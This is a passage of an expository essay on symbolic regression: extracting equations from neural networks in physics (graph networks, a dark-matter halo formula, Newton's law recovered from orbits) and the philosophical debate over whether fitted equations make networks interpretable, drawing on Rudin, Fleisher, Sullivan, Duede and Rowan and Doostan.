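Schmidt and Lipson's systems had only a few variables. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues wanted equations for systems with many interacting bodies. They ran Eureqa, the commercial program that grew out of Schmidt and Lipson's work, directly on data from six bodies attracting one another. It returned an equation that mixed unrelated coordinates and fitted the data badly.

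Their solution was to train a network whose parts match the parts of the physical problem. In a *graph network*, each body is a node, and lines connect the bodies that may affect one another. The network computes a body's acceleration in three steps:

1. A small network, the message function, takes the properties of two bodies and returns a list of numbers, the message.
2. The graph network adds up all the messages that arrive at a body.
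3. A second small network, the node function, turns this sum and the body's own properties into an acceleration.

Newtonian mechanics has the same structure. Each pair of bodies has a force between them, the forces on a body add up, and dividing the total by the body's mass gives its acceleration.

This division makes the search much smaller. Suppose the right formula combines two unknown functions, with a billion candidates for each. Searching for both at once means considering $10^{18}$ combinations. If the network has already separated the two functions, symbolic regression can fit each on its own, which leaves only two billion candidates to consider. The message function is still a network with hundreds of units, but its only inputs are the masses and charges of two bodies and their relative position.

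The messages need not be forces, however. The network could spread the information over a hundred numbers in some redundant code. Cranmer and colleagues therefore tried to keep the messages small, and they sketch a proof that small messages have to be forces in disguise. Suppose the network is perfectly accurate for any number of bodies, and ignore the masses. Let $g$ be the node function, $e_1$ and $e_2$ two messages, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ the true forces. With one neighbour, $g(e_1) = f_1$. With two,

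$$g(e_1 + e_2) = f_1 + f_2 = g(e_1) + g(e_2).$$

So $g$ must be linear. If a message also has as many components as the force, and $g$ is invertible, each message is the true force with its axes rotated or stretched.

They tested this on simulations with known force laws, using four designs for the messages. The table gives the prediction error for particles joined by springs in two dimensions, and how well the true force accounts for the main message components (1 is a perfect match). The last column gives the number of force laws that symbolic regression recovered across eight simulations.

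| Message design | Prediction error | Match with true force | Laws recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers, no restriction | 0.047 | 0.032 | 0 of 8 |
| Only 2 or 3 numbers, as many as the space has dimensions | 0.046 | 1.000 | 8 of 8 |
| 100 numbers, with a penalty on their size | 0.045 | 1.000 | 6 of 8 |
| 100 noisy numbers, with a penalty on the information they carry | 1.7 | 0.883 | 4 of 8 |

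The first three networks predict the springs almost equally well, but none of the eight laws could be recovered from the unrestricted one, so good predictions were not enough to make the network translatable. The penalty on size works because it drives most of the hundred numbers in each message towards zero. Such messages are called *sparse*. The penalty failed in two cases, both simulations of electric charges.

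For a force that weakens in proportion to distance, the selected equation for one message component was

$$\frac{4.59\,m_2\,\Delta y - 15.5\,m_2\,\Delta x}{r^2},$$

where $m_2$ is the other body's mass, $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are its relative position, and $r$ is its distance. A physicist can read this as a mixture of the two components of the expected force. It is proportional to the other body's mass, and because $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ themselves grow with distance, dividing by $r^2$ leaves a force that falls as $1/r$. The trade-off curve supports the choice. The last two nodes cut the error from 2.48 to 0.47, and six further nodes only reduce it to 0.38.

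An unrestricted network trained on the same force in three dimensions produced a formula about as short. In that formula, the message depends on whether the other body lies above or below, which has nothing to do with the true law. A reader who did not know the law could follow the formula just as easily.

### A new formula for dark matter

In those tests, Cranmer and colleagues already knew the answer. They then tried a problem for which nobody had an exact formula. Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe and gathers in clumps called halos, inside which galaxies form. The task was to predict the density around a halo from the properties of the halo and its neighbours. They expressed this density as the *overdensity* $\delta$, the local density minus the average density, divided by the average. It is 0 where the density is average, 1 where it is twice the average, and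 −1 in empty space.

The data came from a simulation with 215,854 halos. The researchers connected halos within 50 distance units of each other, where a unit is about three million light-years, and trained a graph network with the penalty on message size. Only one of the hundred message numbers ended up carrying any information. Symbolic regression on the message function and the node function then gave a formula for the overdensity of halo $i$:

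$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j\neq i} w(r_{ij})\,(M_j + C_4), \qquad w(r) = \frac{1}{C_5 + (C_6\,r)^{C_7}}$$

Here $M_i$ is the halo's own mass, $M_j$ the mass of a neighbour, and $r_{ij}$ the distance between them. The weight $w$ shrinks with distance, so the sum $e_i$ measures how much mass lies nearby. The researchers refitted the seven constants to the simulation data, so that errors in the network would not carry over:

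| $C_1$ | $C_2$ | $C_3$ | $C_4$ | $C_5$ | $C_6$ | $C_7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.156 | 3.80 | 0.0809 | 0.438 | 7.06 | 15.5 | 20.3 |

The formula has an average error of 0.0882. A hand-designed formula, which adds up the mass within 20 distance units, has an error of 0.121, and predicting the same value for every halo gives 0.421. A second new formula uses the relative speeds of halos instead of their masses and has an error of 0.120, about the same as the hand-designed one. Cranmer and colleagues explain that speed can stand in for mass because heavier halos pull matter towards them faster. They say astronomers can observe halo velocities more directly than masses, so the second formula could be useful in practice.

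The main formula is a good test of the practitioners' case because a reader can learn a lot from it with a pocket calculator. Cranmer and colleagues note that closer neighbours count for more, as one would expect. The exponent of 20.3 makes the weight fall very sharply with distance. At a certain distance, a neighbour counts for half its full weight. A neighbour 10% closer counts for 89%, one 10% farther away for 13%, and one twice as far away for less than a millionth. So the formula in effect adds up what lies within a fixed radius, much like the hand-designed formula. Part of the main formula's advantage may come from fitting the radius to the data, which the comparison does not rule out.

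A reader can also see the equation's limits. Both terms of the fraction are positive, so the prediction can never fall below −0.156, and it will be too high for any halo in a region emptier than this.

The role of the halo's own mass is harder to explain. With its fitted constants, the hand-designed formula predicts a higher overdensity for a heavier halo than for a lighter one with the same neighbours. The new formula predicts a lower one, because $M_i$ is in the denominator. Cranmer and colleagues say that the new formula captures a well-known relationship between a halo's mass and its environment, but they call its other differences from the hand-designed formula "less clear" and leave them to a later study.

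They also tested whether the equation holds up on unfamiliar data. They removed the 20% of halos with an overdensity above 1, repeated the whole procedure on the rest, and got a formula of the same form with similar constants. Then they compared the average errors of the network and the formula:

| | Halos used for training | Denser halos held out |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
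| Equation | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The equation's error is 28% higher than the network's on ordinary halos but 37% lower in the dense regions that neither was fitted to. The network's error more than doubles in those regions, while the equation's rises by a tenth. This is good evidence that an equation can extrapolate better than the network it came from, but the test used a single simulation and one way of dividing the halos.

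The equation's lower average error on the dense halos supports it as a model of halos, but not as an account of the network. The equation and the network must disagree on these halos by at least 0.05 on average to produce such a large difference in their average errors. The equation is more accurate there because it leaves out something that the network does.

### Newton's law from thirty years of orbits

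Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to real observations. They took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from a NASA database, at half-hour steps from 1980 to 2013. They trained a graph network on the first thirty years and kept the last three for checking.

They built a good deal of physics into the network:

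- **Newton's second law.** The network divides the total of the messages to each body by an adjustable number for that body, which therefore plays the part of its mass.
- **Newton's third law.** For each pair of bodies, the network computes one interaction and applies it to the other body with the opposite sign.
- **Symmetry.** The network receives only relative positions, and the researchers rotated the data at random during training so that no direction in space was special.
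- **Scale.** It works with the logarithms of distances, forces and masses, because these vary enormously across the solar system.

The last choice helps because taking logarithms turns Newton's law of gravitation into a weighted sum, $\log F = \log G + \log M_1 + \log M_2 - 2\log r$, which is about the easiest kind of relation for a network to learn.

After training, the researchers ran PySR on 500 examples of the message function's inputs and outputs, allowing only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Out of more than a hundred million candidates, the one with the highest score was

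$$\vec F = -\frac{G\,M_1M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r.$$

Since the arrow $\vec r$ has length $r$, the strength of this force is $GM_1M_2/r^2$, which is Newton's law. The fitted value of $G$ was also close to the true one.

The network had to infer the masses from the orbits, and its estimates were off by about 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the message function with the equation and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to about 1.6%. The remaining errors arise because the orbits contain little information about the masses of small moons such as Nereid and Hyperion. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so its mass affects only the motion of other bodies, and these moons pull on other bodies very weakly.

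The network predicted the next acceleration to within about 0.2%, but its simulated orbits drifted away from the real ones after several months. The equation's orbits stayed closer, and with the refitted masses it did as well as Newton's law with the correct values. So replacing the network with an equation improved both the predictions and the estimates of hidden quantities.

Lemos and colleagues also say that the equation, unlike the network, can model the motion of galaxies, and that it should work at any scale because it is correct. But their evidence that it is correct at other scales is that physicists had already tested Newton's law far beyond these 31 bodies. A newly found equation that fit the data equally well would lack that evidence.

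### What these successes depended on

The searches involved few variables because the message functions take the properties of just two bodies. The researchers simplified the task further by supplying the distance $r$ as an input. Without the graph network to break up the problem, the search failed even with only six bodies.

The networks also had physical assumptions built into their architecture. Lemos and colleagues write that they could recover the law only because of these assumptions, particularly Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. The method still had to discover how the force depends on the masses and the distance, which is a substantial discovery, but it started from most of the framework that Newton had to invent. General-purpose networks have less of this structure. Other researchers trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on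 planetary orbits, and it predicted them well without yielding Newton's law.

The researchers had reason to expect a short equation, because they had written the simulated force laws themselves and the law of gravitation was centuries old. Only the dark-matter problem lacked an exact formula, and even there an existing formula based on nearby mass worked fairly well. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) recover force laws again with newer software, and they warn that a short equation often does not exist in the variables that scientists happen to measure.

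These problems limit how often the method will produce an equation worth reading, but they do not show that the equations are hard to understand once someone has them. Most networks do not have parts that correspond to forces, and nobody knows whether a short equation exists for an image classifier with thousands of pixels as inputs.

### How practitioners judge the method now

Bartlett and colleagues, who organised a two-day Royal Society meeting on symbolic regression in April 2025, do not expect the method to find many new laws as fundamental as general relativity. They see more promise where many simple parts interact and nobody can derive the overall behaviour from the rules for the parts, as in galaxy formation and superconductivity.

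They also value equations that are not proposed as laws. An *emulator* is a quick formula that approximates a slow simulation. At the meeting, Bartlett presented emulators for the large-scale structure of the universe, which the organisers described as far more effective than ones based on neural networks. Such a formula can show which inputs the simulation is most sensitive to, even if it has no deeper meaning.

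They recommend symbolic regression when a scientist wants an explicit formula and has reason to expect a concise one. The successes above met both conditions. If only accuracy matters, or if the problem involves many interrelated variables, they think a neural network may be better.

They are more cautious about extrapolation than the dark-matter result alone might suggest. An equation may extrapolate well if its form is close to the true relationship, but otherwise it can fail dramatically outside the training data, however well it fits that data. Participants at the meeting stressed that a low average error is not enough to validate an equation. They asked for methods that show how uncertainty in the data affects the equation and where people can trust it. The organisers add that the field has mostly lacked statistical rigour.

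Makke and Chawla (2025), in *A Perspective on Symbolic Machine Learning in Physical Sciences*, report that most applications in physics use simulated data and very few use noisy experimental data. Besides the solar-system study, they describe two successes with data from particle collisions. In one, the search found a function close to the Tsallis function, which physicists already fit to such data. In the other, it found a function resembling the Lund string model, a standard account of how new particles form in a collision. They consider this the first experimental confirmation of that model. Physicists could make sense of both equations because they already had a function or model to compare each with. Makke and Chawla conclude that human intervention and prior knowledge are essential for valid results.

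Practitioners are less clear about what makes an equation interpretable. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) attributes the method's appeal to its balance of accuracy and interpretability. According to *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025), researchers in the field use the word "interpretability" extensively but hesitate to define it, and they often treat an equation as interpretable if it has few terms. By that standard, the dark-matter formula is interpretable, although the people who found it could not yet explain all of its features.

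## The view that a fitted equation only hides the opacity

On the densest halos, the dark-matter formula did better than the network it was fitted to because it left out something that the network does. Critics of fitted equations think such omissions are typical. In their view, a short equation offered to explain a network leaves the network as opaque as before and makes the opacity harder to notice.

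### What the equation leaves out

Let $f(x)$ be the network's output for an input $x$, $e(x)$ the equation's output, and $r(x)$ the residual. Then

$$f(x) = e(x) + r(x).$$

A network's output can be written as the sum of any equation $e(x)$, good or bad, and a residual $r(x)$, because the residual is defined as the difference between the network's output and the equation's. People who keep using the network still rely on $r(x)$, and they learn nothing about it by reading $e(x)$.

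The residual is also nearly as complicated as the network. Suppose the shortest exact description of a network takes 10,000 symbols, and someone fits a 20-symbol equation to it. The equation and the residual together describe the network exactly, so describing the residual must take about 9,980 symbols or more, however well the equation fits.

If the residual never exceeded a thousandth of the output, few users would mind that nobody could describe it. The critics' case therefore depends on whether the residual is large on inputs that matter, and it could be large there even if the equation fits well on average.

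Suppose a network recommends one milligram of a drug per kilogram of body weight for most patients. One patient in a thousand lacks an enzyme that breaks the drug down, and for these patients the network recommends a tenth of the usual dose. Someone fits the equation "dose = weight" to the network's recommendations.

| Patient weighing 70 kg | Network | Equation | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal enzyme (999 in 1,000) | 70 mg | 70 mg | 0 mg |
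| Enzyme missing (1 in 1,000) | 7 mg | 70 mg | −63 mg |

If patients' weights average 70 kg with a standard deviation of 15 kg, the equation accounts for 98% of the variance in the network's recommended doses and differs from them by an average of 0.06 mg. But for the patients whom the drug could poison, the equation's dose is ten times the network's.

A search for an equation might easily miss patients who lack the enzyme. Lemos and colleagues used 500 examples to recover the law of gravitation. A random sample of 500 patients has a 61% chance of including nobody who lacks the enzyme, and in that case "dose = weight" fits the sample perfectly. There is a 37% chance that neither this sample nor a further 500 patients set aside for testing would include anyone who lacks it.

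A doctor who has read only the equation will believe that the network's dose depends only on weight. When the network recommends 7 mg, she may mistake the low dose for a malfunction and override it. If the network had instead wrongly learned to cut the dose for some harmless condition, the equation would hide the error.

One response is to put part of the residual back into the formula. *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (2026) does this for networks that predict properties of materials and molecules. Its simple version replaces what the network learned with formulas alone, a second adds linear correction terms, and a third adds them only to the component that the formulas fit worst. More terms can bring the formula closer to the data, but they also give the reader more to follow. The original deep networks generally still predict best, so the formulas leave out something useful.

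### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The best-known version of the objection comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses models that influence bail, parole and medical treatment. Companies and researchers often pair such a model with a simpler one meant to explain it. Rudin argues that if the simpler model matched the original on every input, people could use it and throw the original away. An explanation that people need alongside the original therefore "must be wrong", because it differs from the original on some inputs.

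She adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that people who cannot tell when it is wrong cannot trust it. This is slightly overstated, because anyone with both the network and the equation can run them on a given case and see whether they agree. A hospital could flag every patient for whom the two doses differ by more than 5 mg, which in the example would be exactly the patients without the enzyme. Staff would then know the size of each patient's residual, but they would still have to find out why the doses differ.

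Rudin's stronger point is that two models can produce the same outputs for different reasons. Models that predict whether someone will be arrested again typically use age and criminal history. In the data she has worked with, both correlate with race. A simple model could therefore reproduce many of the predictions from race alone, even if the original never received race as an input. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica overlooked this when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history.

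Symbolic regression has the same weakness. When two inputs nearly always rise and fall together, a formula can use either with little effect on its error. Comparing outputs on ordinary data will not reveal that a formula uses the wrong input, so someone has to change one input while holding the other fixed. Rudin would call such formulas summaries of a model's predictions, or trends in them, and would keep the word "explanation" for accounts of what the model computes.

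Rudin advises building a readable model from the start. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, but she says a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests equally well. COMPAS's longer form also gives staff more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

She also describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the team could read its models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated. Correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

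This evidence comes from tables of data whose columns already have a meaning. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision, where she thinks researchers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Her argument is not against short equations themselves, since a short equation that people use instead of the network is the kind of readable model she recommends.

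### Replacing the network or standing beside it

Replacing a network with an equation removes the hidden opacity, because nobody relies on the residual any more, but it may also reduce accuracy. If the equation is only used to explain the network, the network still produces every output, so the hidden opacity remains.

Tan and colleagues' software, SymTorch, supports both uses. In one test of replacement, they trained a network to predict the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection whose motion is chaotic. The network compressed many measurements into a few variables, predicted how those variables change, and converted the result back. Tan and colleagues then replaced the middle step with equations. The original network predicted best on the one trajectory used for training, but the equations had a much lower average error over 200 trajectories with random starting points. Removing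 the residual apparently helped because it had captured patterns specific to the training trajectory.

Tan and colleagues also replaced a small part of a language model with equations. They replaced blocks in one to seven layers and left the rest as an ordinary network. The model ran 2% to 19% faster but became worse at predicting text. They attribute most of this decline to reducing the data to fewer dimensions before searching for equations, and little of it to the equations themselves.

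Their software also lets the rest of the network keep training to compensate for the errors an equation introduces. This may restore accuracy, but it could also move part of what the residual did into layers nobody has translated into equations.

SymTorch is also used to explain networks. A method called SLIME fits a short equation to a network's behaviour around one input, whereas the older LIME fits a linear equation. In tests on eight datasets, SLIME's equations predicted the network's outputs better than LIME's did. The network still makes the decisions, though, and the local equation may not capture everything that goes into them.

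The two uses also require different evidence. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, distinguishes how a simple model represents a more complex model from how a model represents the world. An equation used alongside a network needs evidence that it represents the network, while one that replaces the network needs evidence that it represents the world, and an imperfect match with the network then doesn't count against it.

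Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning’s Black Box Explanation Problems*, argues that scientists ultimately want to understand phenomena, and that understanding the network is only a means to that end. He describes symbolic regression as a way to match a network's successful predictions with a model that scientists can read. On this view, the critics are right that a fitted equation does not explain the network, but their objection has little force against many scientific uses, such as the dark-matter formula. Boge cautions that researchers have mostly used symbolic regression this way on well-understood benchmark data, and that doing so with unfamiliar data could be significantly harder.

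### An equation says nothing about training

Even a perfect equation for a finished network would not reveal how the network came to compute it. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, study this side of the problem. Their "learning opacity" is somewhat broader than training-opacity. It covers everything people fail to understand about how the weights change during training, such as why one run settles quickly and another never does. They trace it to three features of training:

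- **Sensitivity to the starting weights.** Engineers draw the initial weights at random from some distribution. In one study that Stein and Raidl cite, changing only the parameters of that distribution changed the test error by up to 12%. In another, a network learned its task with one such choice and failed to with another.
- **Feedback.** Each adjustment to a weight depends on the current values of the other weights, and it changes the values on which later adjustments depend. No simple chain of causes leads from the data to a particular weight.
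- **Sensitivity to the training data.** Both the examples and their order affect the result. In an experiment they describe, a change to a single training image, too slight for anyone to see, reversed a network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

Engineers can inspect every line of code, every example and every update, so the difficulty does not come from secrecy. Stein and Raidl suspect that some of it is irreducible, because removing these features would change how networks learn. They suggest that reducing opacity by any means other than building interpretable algorithms from the outset "might be a pipe dream", a view close to Rudin's advice. But their evidence concerns training and does not show that a finished network must remain inference-opaque.

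This limitation matters in practice when an equation is used alongside a network. Suppose the hospital finds that the network sometimes recommends a tenth of the usual dose. The hospital will want to know whether the network learned this from many patients who lacked the enzyme or from a few typing errors, and no one can determine that from an equation fitted to the network's outputs. The equation may also fail to describe the next network that engineers train, even if they change very little.

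Once an equation has replaced the network, the network's training history matters much less, because people can test the equation directly and refit its constants to data, as Cranmer and colleagues did with their dark-matter formula.

### Is a fitted equation like the ideal gas law?

Defenders of simplified explanations point out that many falsehoods are useful in science. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) divides the critics' argument into three claims: simple explanations compute a different function from the network, they match the network imperfectly, and an explanation with both faults probably gives no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two claims and rejects the third.

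His main example is the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of $n$ moles of gas, with $R$ a constant. The law treats molecules as if they did not interact. They do, but a student who learns the law still gains some understanding of gases. Philosophers call such a deliberate falsehood an *idealisation*.

Fleisher describes three ways idealisations help. They make a model simple enough to grasp. They can show which factors make no difference, as the ideal gas law does by setting molecular interactions to zero. They can also direct attention to one pattern by suppressing others. For example, biologists use a model to explain why vampire bats share food. The model falsely assumes that the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually, which lets the biologists isolate the long-term benefit of returning favours.

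Fleisher argues that LIME's linear models have all three features, so their mismatch with a network need not prevent understanding. The same reasoning would apply to a short nonlinear equation. He grants that simplicity alone proves little, since anyone can write a simple model that is plainly false.

Whether the comparison supports a particular equation depends on what makes the gas law safe to use. Sullivan, who objects that Fleisher stops short of asking whether particular methods succeed as idealisations, points out that molecular interactions have almost no effect at low pressure and high temperature. Physicists can also calculate how small the effect is. The *virial equation* adds corrections to the gas law:

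$$\frac{PV}{nRT} = 1 + B\,\frac{n}{V} + C\left(\frac{n}{V}\right)^2 + \dots$$

The numbers $B$ and $C$ depend on the gas and its temperature. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, $B$ is about −0.12 litres per mole. At ordinary pressure, a mole fills about 24 litres, so the first correction is −0.005, or half a percent. At twenty times that pressure, a mole fills roughly 1.2 litres and the correction is about ten percent. A physicist therefore knows before measuring anything where the simple law will begin to fail, and can switch to a more detailed one.

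Unlike in the gas case, the residual of "dose = weight" is not a series of shrinking corrections, and nothing in the equation indicates which patients it fails. Fleisher considers a related worry, that physicists can derive their idealised laws from more detailed ones, while nobody derives a LIME model from a network. He replies that an idealisation can indicate which features are irrelevant without such a derivation. That may be so, but in the gas case users also learn the size of the error from the derivation, and without one they have to measure it.

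Sullivan notes that the gas law works partly because its users generally know which of its assumptions are false. But someone who reads "dose = weight" cannot tell whether the enzyme is absent because the network does not use it or because the search missed it.

Sullivan proposes tests for whether a simplified account of a model is a successful idealisation, and they are easy to apply to the dosing example:

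| Test | What it requires | "Dose = weight" |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | The simple model gives the same output as the network for every input | Fails for 1 patient in 1,000 |
| Elimination | Removing the features that the simple model treats as irrelevant leaves the network's output unchanged | Fails for the same patients, whose dose rises from 7 mg to 70 mg |
| Probability | One of the other tests succeeds more often than a chosen threshold | Passes at any threshold below 99.9% |

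The probability test counts all patients equally, so it is too lenient where errors matter most. The elimination test is more useful because it identifies the missing variable, but someone has to run it on a patient without the enzyme. Sullivan judges that LIME and SHAP, both popular tools for ranking inputs by importance, do not reliably meet these standards. She knows of no experiment that runs the elimination test itself, so her judgement rests partly on indirect evidence. For example, other researchers have built classifiers for which neither tool reveals the most important input.

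She also gives an example from outside machine learning, a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. Its users wanted to know who was responsible for the pollution, and the simplification shifted the blame from roads to farms. The same simplification might have been harmless in a model with another purpose.

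Fleisher concedes that explanation methods may not yet produce well-supported models in many of their uses, and that different methods often disagree about the same decision. His argument refutes the claim that an imperfect equation can never give understanding, but it does not show that any particular equation does. Showing that requires finding out which inputs produce large residuals and whether those inputs matter for the equation's intended purpose.

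### Justifying the equation by other means

Another reply is that the network is opaque, but its opacity need not affect what scientists learn with its help. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, relies on an old distinction between how people arrive at an idea and how they justify it. A chemist who gets a hypothesis from a dream can test it without anyone understanding the dream.

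His main example is from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots by geometric and algebraic quantities, and they suspected that the two were connected. In 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from a knot's geometric quantities. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, which suggested a real connection. The researchers then measured how strongly each input affected the network's error, and three stood out.

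The mathematicians used these three quantities to define a new one, the natural slope, and conjectured a relation between it and the signature. They then constructed knots that violated the conjecture, revised it, and proved the revised version. Readers can check the proof without knowing that a network was involved, and the network's opacity has no bearing on whether the theorem is true.

An equation that a search extracts from a network can also be justified without explaining the network. Scientists can treat it as a hypothesis about the world and test it on new data or try to derive it. The history of the knot theorem shows why this separate justification matters, since the first conjecture was false even though the network had identified the right quantities.

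Duede limits his claim to networks that only suggest ideas. When a network's outputs are the findings, as with predicted protein structures, he thinks scientists usually need access to its reasoning to justify them. His reply therefore supports using an equation in place of a network more than using one alongside it. A knot theorem can also be proved, whereas an equation about galaxies or materials may be supported only by successful tests, which cover only the conditions for which someone has data.

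### Reliable without being understood

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that people may be justified in believing a computer simulation's results even if nobody can follow all its steps, as long as the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this position *computational reliabilism*. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: checks of the program and its results, agreement between differently built models, the past successes and failures of similar simulations, and expert knowledge.

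On this view, a hospital might be justified in using the dosing network without an equation. A doctor could then rely on the recommended dose without knowing why it is so low, so the network can be trustworthy and remain just as opaque. Boge adds that outside checks may not always establish reliability, and that scientists may sometimes need to know whether a model obeys certain principles.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the position to machine learning and warns against equating reliability with accuracy. He discusses a 2016 network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with about 95% accuracy. When its developers retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not merely memorised the photographs. They then announced a "law of normality" for the faces of non-criminals. Durán holds that no level of accuracy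 could justify believing that someone is a criminal because of their facial features. A short formula for such a law would have been easy to read and might have fitted the photographs well, but neither quality would have been a reason to believe it.

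## The view that an equation needs a theory behind it

In *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, the engineers Conor Rowan and Alireza Doostan argue that scientists can call an equation interpretable only if theory explains why the relation it describes should hold. Even if a formula for identifying criminals by their faces fitted every photograph, for example, readers would want to know why faces should be related to crime. Rowan and Doostan argue that most researchers who search for equations have settled for short ones instead of requiring such an explanation.

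### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Rowan and Doostan reviewed sixteen papers on finding equations from data and distinguished three meanings of "interpretable". Sparsity means an equation is compact and uses familiar functions. Transparency means a reader can easily infer how the equation behaves over a wide range of inputs. Mechanism means a reader understands what the equation stands for physically.

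All sixteen papers use sparsity as a criterion for interpretability, eight also use transparency, and two use mechanism. Seven use sparsity alone. The counts involve some guesswork because few of the papers define interpretability. The original SINDy paper never discusses it explicitly, so Rowan and Doostan infer its position from a comparison with Kepler. They also describe a paper on material models as mixing all three meanings, but their table doesn't mark it for mechanism, though adding the mark would hardly change the pattern. *Introduction to Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (2025) still credits such equations with "inherent transparency".

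Physicists have some reason to like short equations, since many successful theories consist of them. Rowan and Doostan assume that natural systems reduce to a few simple principles, although they call this a prejudice that need not hold everywhere. But they argue that one cannot infer a mechanism from a short equation, even though simple mechanisms often produce short equations.

### The same equation for a beam and an exam

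Their first example is a thought experiment. An engineer clamps one end of an elastic beam, pushes on the free end with a force $F$, and records how far that end moves, $u$. A search over powers of $F$ returns

$$u = \lambda_1 F - \lambda_2 F^2,$$

with both constants positive. She recognises the first term as ordinary elasticity, in which doubling the force doubles the movement. The second makes the beam stiffer as it bends further. The equation also implies that beyond a force of $\lambda_1/2\lambda_2$ the end of the beam starts to come back. If $\lambda_1 = 2$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, the movement reaches 10 at a force of 10 and returns to zero at a force of 20. She knows that pushing harder does not straighten a beam, so she disregards that part of the curve.

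She could do all this only because she already knew how beams behave. The fit gave her two constants, which may be useful, but Rowan and Doostan point out that anyone who can interpret both terms has little of fundamental interest to learn from them.

Now let $F$ be the hours a student spends studying for an exam, and $u$ the student's score relative to the average. With the same constants, scores peak at ten hours. Students who study longer may be exhausted, weaker students may study more, or the search may have fitted a parabola to data that only level off. The equation gives no reason to prefer any of these explanations, and studying has no theory comparable to mechanics that would help a reader decide which part of the curve to distrust.

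These two are the same equation, so if shortness made equations interpretable, they would be equally interpretable. The complete answer to why the predicted score falls after ten hours is that $F$ has passed $\lambda_1/2\lambda_2$. Rowan and Doostan think this answer would satisfy a machine learning researcher, but that a scientist would go on to ask why students' scores behave that way.

### An unfamiliar term and an ugly formula

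Another of their thought experiments concerns a substance that moves along a line, such as a pollutant in a river. Let $c$ be its concentration at position $x$ and time $t$. Subscripts mark rates of change: $c_t$ is how fast the concentration changes over time, $c_x$ is how steeply it changes along the line, and $c_{xx}$ is how fast that slope itself changes. A search returns

$$c_t = -\lambda_1 c_x + \lambda_2 c_{xx} + \lambda_3 c - \lambda_4\,|c_x|\,c,$$

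and the equation even predicts new data correctly. A specialist recognises the current that carries the pollutant along ($\lambda_1$), its gradual spreading ($\lambda_2$) and a chemical reaction ($\lambda_3$). Rowan and Doostan label the last term with a question mark.

That term is not hard to read. The last two terms together change the concentration at a rate of $c\,(\lambda_3 - \lambda_4|c_x|)$. If the constants are positive, the reaction term adds pollutant and the other term removes it, faster where the concentration changes steeply along the river. With $\lambda_3 = 0.2$ and $\lambda_4 = 0.1$, more pollutant is removed than added wherever the slope is steeper than 2. A specialist can work all this out without knowing what is removing the pollutant.

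Rowan and Doostan argue that if readers may dismiss any term they do not recognise as an error, a search can never discover anything. Researchers have other ways to expose a spurious term, such as checking whether it holds up in fresh data, but a term that held up would be no easier to understand.

For contrast, they take a published formula for the energy that a rubber-like material stores when something deforms it. Other researchers obtained it from data with a neural network that they had pushed towards few connections:

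$$\hat\Psi = 0.398J - 6.686 + 3.095\log\!\left(1 + A^{1.314}\,B^{0.515}\,C^{1.874}\right),$$

where $A = 1+e^{-1.356I_2}$, $B = 1+e^{0.755I_1}$ and $C = 1+e^{0.135I_1-0.329J-0.319I_2}$. Here $J$ is the material's volume relative to its original volume, and $I_1$ and $I_2$ are standard measures of how far it has stretched. Hardly anyone could look at this and say how the energy responds to a given stretch. But Rowan and Doostan find its meaning abundantly clear, because continuum mechanics, the theory of deformable materials, has a place for exactly this relation between deformation and stored energy.

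The theory also makes it possible to check the formula in a way that nobody could check the exam equation. An undeformed piece of material has $J = 1$ and $I_1 = I_2 = 3$, and by the usual convention it stores no energy. For those values, the formula gives −0.005, which is close enough to zero.

### The definition

Rowan and Doostan therefore propose that a learned model is interpretable if it can be derived from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical component of a model that can be. Newton's gravitational constant is such a component, because physicists have to measure its value but the theory specifies its role. In the fields Rowan and Doostan know best, the basic principles are mostly the conservation of mass, momentum and energy.

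Shortness appears nowhere in the definition, and its verdicts often go against what a reader might expect from an equation's appearance:

| Equation | Short? | Easy to see how it behaves? | Interpretable on their definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | yes | yes | yes |
| Exam scores | yes | yes | no |
| Pollutant, with the unknown term | yes | mostly | no |
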